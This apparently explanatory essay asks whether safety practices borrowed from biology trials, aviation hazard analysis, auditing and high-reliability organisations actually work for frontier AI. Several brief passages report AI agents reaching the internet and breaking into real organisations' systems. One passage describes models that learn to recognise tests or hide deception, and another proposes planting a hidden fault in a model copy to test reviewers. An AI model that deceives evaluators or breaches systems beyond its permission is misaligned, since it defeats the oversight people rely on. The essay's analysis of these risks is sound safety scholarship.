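Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial between June and August 2025. They assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and asked them to carry out a series of laboratory tasks. About four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five without it (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant.

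People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was significant on its own. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that models of that time didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in a few weeks. It doesn't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, the main result is compatible with AI having almost doubled the completion rate.

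The result also depends on what researchers measure. In a smaller trial that Anthropic reported in May 2025, participants wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Both findings could be correct. A developer who relied on written plans alone might overestimate the danger, but the laboratory trial might not show how much a skilled person could do with a better plan.

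Results like these go out of date much faster than those of drug trials. Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, but it used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released several generations of stronger ones. People also get better at using AI. The trial therefore can't show that today's models give novices little help.

Trials of programmers have become outdated in the same way. In 2025 METR found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. When METR repeated the study with newer tools, it estimated that returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, though the uncertainty range included no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers now avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI. Biology trials could run into a similar problem as search engines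 include more AI, because the comparison group would be using it too.

A trial helps reduce harm if a developer uses the result to decide what safeguards a model needs, and repeats the trial before the result goes out of date.

### Looking for hazards before they cause harm

Engineers in aviation and other industries use two established methods to find hazards. In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), they list the ways each part of a system or step of a process could fail and work out what would follow. They often score each failure on how severe, how frequent and how hard to detect it would be, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

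*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the losses people want to prevent. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. They then ask how each instruction could be unsafe. The controller might fail to give it, give it when it shouldn't be given, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. This can uncover possible accidents in which every component works as designed.

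With hindsight, OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests in July 2026 is a good example. An STPA analyst would treat "restart the tests" as an instruction and ask when giving it would be unsafe. It would be unsafe, for example, if a team had seen agents reach the internet but the people giving the instruction didn't understand how serious that was. The analyst would then recommend a way for such warnings to reach those people, without having to explain anything inside the model.

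For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on machine learning in industry about both methods. The interviewees thought the methods could bring useful structure to an inconsistent process, but saw serious obstacles to fitting them into a fast-moving industry. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the researchers applied both methods to systems that generate images from text. They found hazards in how teams prepared data, how models interacted, and how people used the product, many of which they would have missed by examining the model alone. Kierans and colleagues cite this research as showing that the methods reveal hazards but need continuous monitoring after release to remain workable.

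Simon Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for controlling an AI agent. He listed unsafe instructions and explored some of them in detail. He concluded that STPA can identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis may miss, which addresses Leveson's own complaint that people assessing a safety case may not notice what is missing. He also concluded that AI models could do part of the analysis.

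FMEA seems harder to apply to a frontier model than STPA, because FMEA scores require some idea of how often each failure happens, which STPA doesn't need.

None of these studies shows that either method made an AI system less harmful. Rismani and colleagues collected opinions and lists of hazards, and Mylius analysed a hypothetical system. Even outside AI, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) relies largely on comparisons in which STPA found more causes of accidents than older methods did. Finding more hazards is useful only if somebody removes them, and a long list can distract from the few that matter. A fair test would compare similar teams working on the same system for the same amount of time, some with STPA and some without, by counting the serious problems each team had prevented after a year.

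### What the working practices share

A borrowed practice can work on AI even when there are few real-world outcomes to count. Hurricane scores, crash counts and randomised trials all measure something that happens outside the network, but nobody establishes differential privacy by counting leaks. Its guarantee is as good on the first day of use as after ten years.

A better explanation is that each practice lets people justify a specific claim without knowing what the network has learned. Random assignment makes two groups comparable whether or not anyone understands the model. The privacy proof uses a limit and added noise, and the storm's path can be used to check the forecast because the forecast doesn't affect it. Hazard analysis doesn't require knowing what the network has learned either, but so far it has produced questions for engineers to answer, not a tested claim about safety.

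This explanation fits robotaxis least well. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven by many versions of its software, so using them to predict next month's crashes assumes that the next version won't be much worse. Justifying that assumption requires knowledge of the system, which Waymo's safety case is supposed to provide.

Waymo's fleet drives enough to partly check the assumption. It covered about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At its average rate, it would have about 34 crashes with injuries over that distance, so the company would probably notice within a few months if a new version doubled the rate. But the expected number of serious injuries in the same period is about 0.6, and an increase to 1.1 would be impossible to distinguish from bad luck.

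Waymo therefore has to use minor crashes as a warning of serious ones. This is reasonable for cars because the same mistake often causes a worse injury at a higher speed. Developers of frontier models can also count many minor failures, but they don't yet know whether a model with fewer of them is less likely to cause a catastrophe.

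## Why do organisations copy a practice without what made it work?

Sociologists have long argued that organisations can most easily survive by appearing to follow good practice when outsiders can't judge their results. A weather service that only pretended to check its forecasts would soon lose credibility, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed. It is much harder to tell whether an AI company's safety policy has prevented a catastrophe.

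### Rules that make an organisation look responsible

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations have so many rules and departments that hardly affect their work. The usual theory was that formal structures coordinate complicated work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations also adopt them for *legitimacy*, so that courts, investors and the public accept them as properly run. A business puts up No Smoking signs, whether or not anyone enforces them, because it could look negligent without them. It may also pay for economic forecasts that nobody reads, so that if its plans fail, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

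General rules often fit particular jobs badly, so organisations let the work diverge from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call *decoupling*. Managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid measuring results, and try to minimise inspection, which might reveal the gap. Decoupling is harder for a carmaker than for a school, because customers can inspect a car. For the same reason, it is harder for a frontier developer when it sells a coding assistant than when it says it has made a catastrophe unlikely.

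Anthropic's early testing shows some decoupling, since its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety margin its policy required. But Anthropic disclosed this itself, which an organisation avoiding inspection would not do.

Meyer and Rowan don't accuse anyone of fraud. They think people who take part in the ceremony often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. They take no position on whether such organisations do less good overall. Their theory explains how a practice can spread without working, but it can't show that any particular practice is useless.

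### Why the copies look alike

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in a field more alike. *Coercive* pressure comes from governments and others with power over the organisations. *Mimetic* pressure is the temptation to copy others when nobody is sure what to do. *Normative* pressure comes from professionals, who learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

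*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells one of their examples. WNET, a public television station in New York, depended on government money, which the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many independent departments with a more top-down structure, and it came to look like any other broadcaster.

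AI companies' safety frameworks seem to have spread through all three pressures. Nobody knew how best to manage these risks when Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, or when OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, sixteen companies promised governments in Seoul that they would set risk thresholds. California has since required the largest developers to publish a framework. Staff also move between a few companies and evaluators, and take their ideas with them.

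Similar frameworks can still be effective. Airlines resemble one another partly because they copied things that worked. But if AI companies copy one another, the fact that every leading developer has a framework is much weaker evidence that frameworks work than if each had reached the idea independently.

### Audit as ritual

Auditing has spread in a similar way. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) describes how it grew explosively in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as medical, environmental and teaching audits joined financial ones. Power attributes this growth to political demands for accountability and control. Auditors can't examine everything an organisation does, so they often check its system for controlling itself. They might confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure without finding out whether its patients are safer. Power calls such audits rituals of verification,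 because they can reassure people without giving them much information about the work.

About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That review could become this kind of ritual, because Anthropic could pass every year with procedures that overlook the main danger. A review of the risk assessment itself would be harder to pass with such procedures, but Anthropic requires one only in limited circumstances.

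### Safety activities that can't find danger

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Drew Rae and Rob Alexander, 2017) describes a related problem in organisations that take safety seriously. Some of their activities make people more confident in a system's safety but cannot reveal that it is dangerous. The paper calls this *probative blindness*.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a review passes 99% of safe systems (the numbers are invented). If the review also passes 97% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance that the system is dangerous only to 9.8%. If it passes 30% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers that chance to about 3%. Both reviews could involve the same number of meetings and produce equally long reports.

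A useful test can stop detecting failures once AI developers train a model to pass it. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, explains this danger by distinguishing evident failures from hidden ones. A flat tyre is evident because the driver soon notices it, while a flat spare may stay hidden until it is needed. If developers stage a situation where a model has a reason to deceive them, and it does, they have found an evident failure. If they then train it to pass such tests, it may become more honest, or it may get better at recognising tests or hiding deception. It will pass in either case, so developers can no longer tell from a pass which of these happened.

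In *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), Rae and David Provan also distinguish safety work, which is what people do in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is how well people are protected from harm. Safety work can show outsiders that an organisation is responsible, express shared values, maintain procedures, or change the physical conditions of the job. Publishing a framework mainly shows outsiders that the organisation is responsible. Cutting off an agent's internet access is closer to changing the physical conditions, and is more likely to prevent a break-in.

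An organisation can also lower its standards without anyone deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Hot gas was not supposed to damage the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. When engineers found damage after an early flight, they analysed it, decided there was enough safety margin, and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal, until the seals failed on a cold morning in January 1986 and Challenger exploded, killing seven people. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, and found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules.

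A developer that judges each new model against the previous one could drift in the same way. If it let each model misbehave 10% more often than the last, the rate of misbehaviour would almost double after seven releases. Such comparisons helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would be less likely to catch a slow decline, which is a good reason to keep a fixed standard as well.

### Did AI companies take the words and weaken the standards?

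Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they make the more serious accusation that AI companies and AI safety organisations have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with weaker ones. They call this "safety revisionism". They worry most about armed forces, whose officials could approve an unsafe system because its paperwork uses familiar terms.

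Much of their evidence concerns changes in meaning:

- *Safety* used to mean preventing a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use. In AI it often refers to a model's abilities, or to whether the model shares its developer's aims.
- A *safety case* is supposed to show that a system meets a limit on risk that society has already accepted. Google DeepMind's framework used one to help set the target.
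- *Red teaming* in computer security tests whether an organisation notices and responds to an attack. In AI it usually means trying to make a model produce harmful output.

Engineers assign some protective functions, such as an emergency shut-off, a *safety integrity level*. At the highest level, the function may fail no more than about once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies have instead claimed, for example, that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or a clear definition.

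The terms did change meaning, but that doesn't prove anyone used them to avoid scrutiny. "Red team" had already changed meaning when computer security took it from war games. The numbers are also missing partly because people don't know them, and even aviation doesn't assign failure rates to ordinary software. But Khlaaf and Myers West have a good reply to this excuse, which is that in a field with enforced limits, a company can't use a system unless it can show the system is safe enough.

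Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they treat dangerous abilities and autonomous behaviour as largely speculative, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems the following year. Some people who borrowed the vocabulary also kept the methods. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that applying systematic safety thinking to tests of a model's abilities can help, and cite a 2022 hazard analysis of code-writing models that Khlaaf wrote with Joshua Achiam and others.

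They blame much of the revisionism on claims that America must beat China in AI, and cite an article co-written by Amodei as an example. Amodei's later proposal to let the government block releases doesn't fit that explanation well. It is closer to a principle they take from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept.

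### Two communities that seldom meet

Systems safety engineers and AI safety researchers worry about many of the same failures but mostly read different work. Engineers can underestimate how unusual learned systems are, and AI researchers who notice that a method doesn't fit can then dismiss the whole discipline behind it.

Refinery engineers estimate the risk if nobody does anything, choose measures to reduce it, and then estimate the *residual risk* that remains. An engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI company that had published a residual risk estimate for its work. A well-run refinery routinely accepts, at most, very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year from a single source. In a 2023 survey, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

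The engineer admits that this comparison sets one hazard in one year against the total risk from a whole field. The engineer also thinks that traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI smarter than people, and that oil companies often use motivated reasoning to avoid shutting down a plant, so this is hardly a case for copying oil companies wholesale. The engineer mainly advises that nobody build AI smarter than people until they know how to do it safely, and that countries agree on this. The engineer also wants AI companies that call their risks acceptable to say how large they think those risks are, and why.

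In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes rejects Achiam's criticism of AI safety researchers but reaches a similar view of AI companies, saying they generally lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to do rigorous safety engineering. One commenter, who had worked on large cloud systems, adds that each improvement beyond about 99.9% reliability costs far more than the last. Companies also have to release fewer features and make changes more slowly. This gives them a strong reason to keep the procedure but skip the expensive work behind it.

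Safety engineers do have some contact with AI researchers. Bloomfield and Rushby presented their analysis at a UK AI Safety Institute conference in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues have since responded in detail to AI researchers' safety cases. But a conference paper changes little unless developers also involve safety engineers in their decisions.

### Could an AI company become a high-reliability organisation?

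Some organisations do dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few disasters. Researchers who studied a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and an aircraft carrier called them *high-reliability organisations*. Their staff study near misses closely, distrust simple explanations and pay attention to what is happening now. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

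The forum post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* asks whether AI companies could work as high reliability organisations. It is based on only about ten hours of reading, and its claims are cautious. The best-known book on the subject recommends changes to an organisation's culture, but the post's author couldn't tell whether anyone had tried them and measured the results. One hospital group reported that its serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The author found that hard to believe, and there is good reason for doubt, because the figure counted only harm that followed a departure from the standard of care, and the group's own risk staff decided which reports might need investigating.

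The author's main doubt is that a mistake in AI research may not show for a long time, whereas a mistake on an aircraft carrier usually causes trouble quickly, so the crew can learn from it. The author suspects that the people who design new aircraft would be a better example to follow than those who fly them. Letting the expert decide is also awkward in AI, because the best model designers may not be good at thinking about security.

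AI companies now get quick feedback on some of their work, because they run large numbers of agents every day. The habit of investigating near misses might have helped OpenAI act on its early warning before the Hugging Face break-in. It would be less useful for deciding whether to train a more powerful model.

That decision requires an organisation that can stop. *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), a follow-up post, argues that an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility at every stage, and that everyone with power must be ready for it, including engineers who could take what they know to a competitor. OpenAI's two-week pause after the break-in shows that a company can briefly stop some of its training, but a pause with no end date would be much harder.

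### When outsiders take the words seriously

An empty rule can become real if somebody starts enforcing it. *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), a study by the sociologist Tim Hallett, describes an American primary school where accountability existed mostly on paper until a new principal began to insist on it. The rules then began to shape what teachers did, but enforcing them also caused turmoil because it disrupted routines the teachers relied on.

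California's SB 53 gives outsiders similar power over AI companies. The largest developers have to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state can fine them if they don't or if they make materially false statements about their compliance. Even a framework that began as imitation can become a real constraint, because it gives a court something to enforce. This is the best argument against dismissing every symbolic commitment.

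Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic cited competition when it weakened its commitments in February 2026, but the threat of fines would tempt any company to weaken its own. Outsiders therefore need to compare successive versions of a framework as well as check compliance with the latest one.

The clearest way to tell a working practice from a symbolic one is to see whether a bad result changes a major decision. GPT-6.1 Astra's poor test results changed one, so those tests were not merely symbolic on that occasion. An organisation's attitude to inspection is also a useful sign, because Meyer and Rowan expect symbolic practices to survive by avoiding inspection. Anthropic's search of its own test records for break-ins is therefore a good sign, and OpenAI's limits on what METR could examine are a bad one.

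A practice that never finds a problem is harder to judge, because there may have been none to find. An outside evaluator could partly test it by secretly training a fault into a copy of a model, giving the copy to the safety team as an ordinary release candidate, and recording whether the team finds the fault and whether anyone with authority then blocks the release. If the team passes the faulty model, its approval of other models is much weaker evidence that they are safe. Even if the team catches the fault, outsiders still won't know whether the company would hold back a real model it badly wanted to sell.
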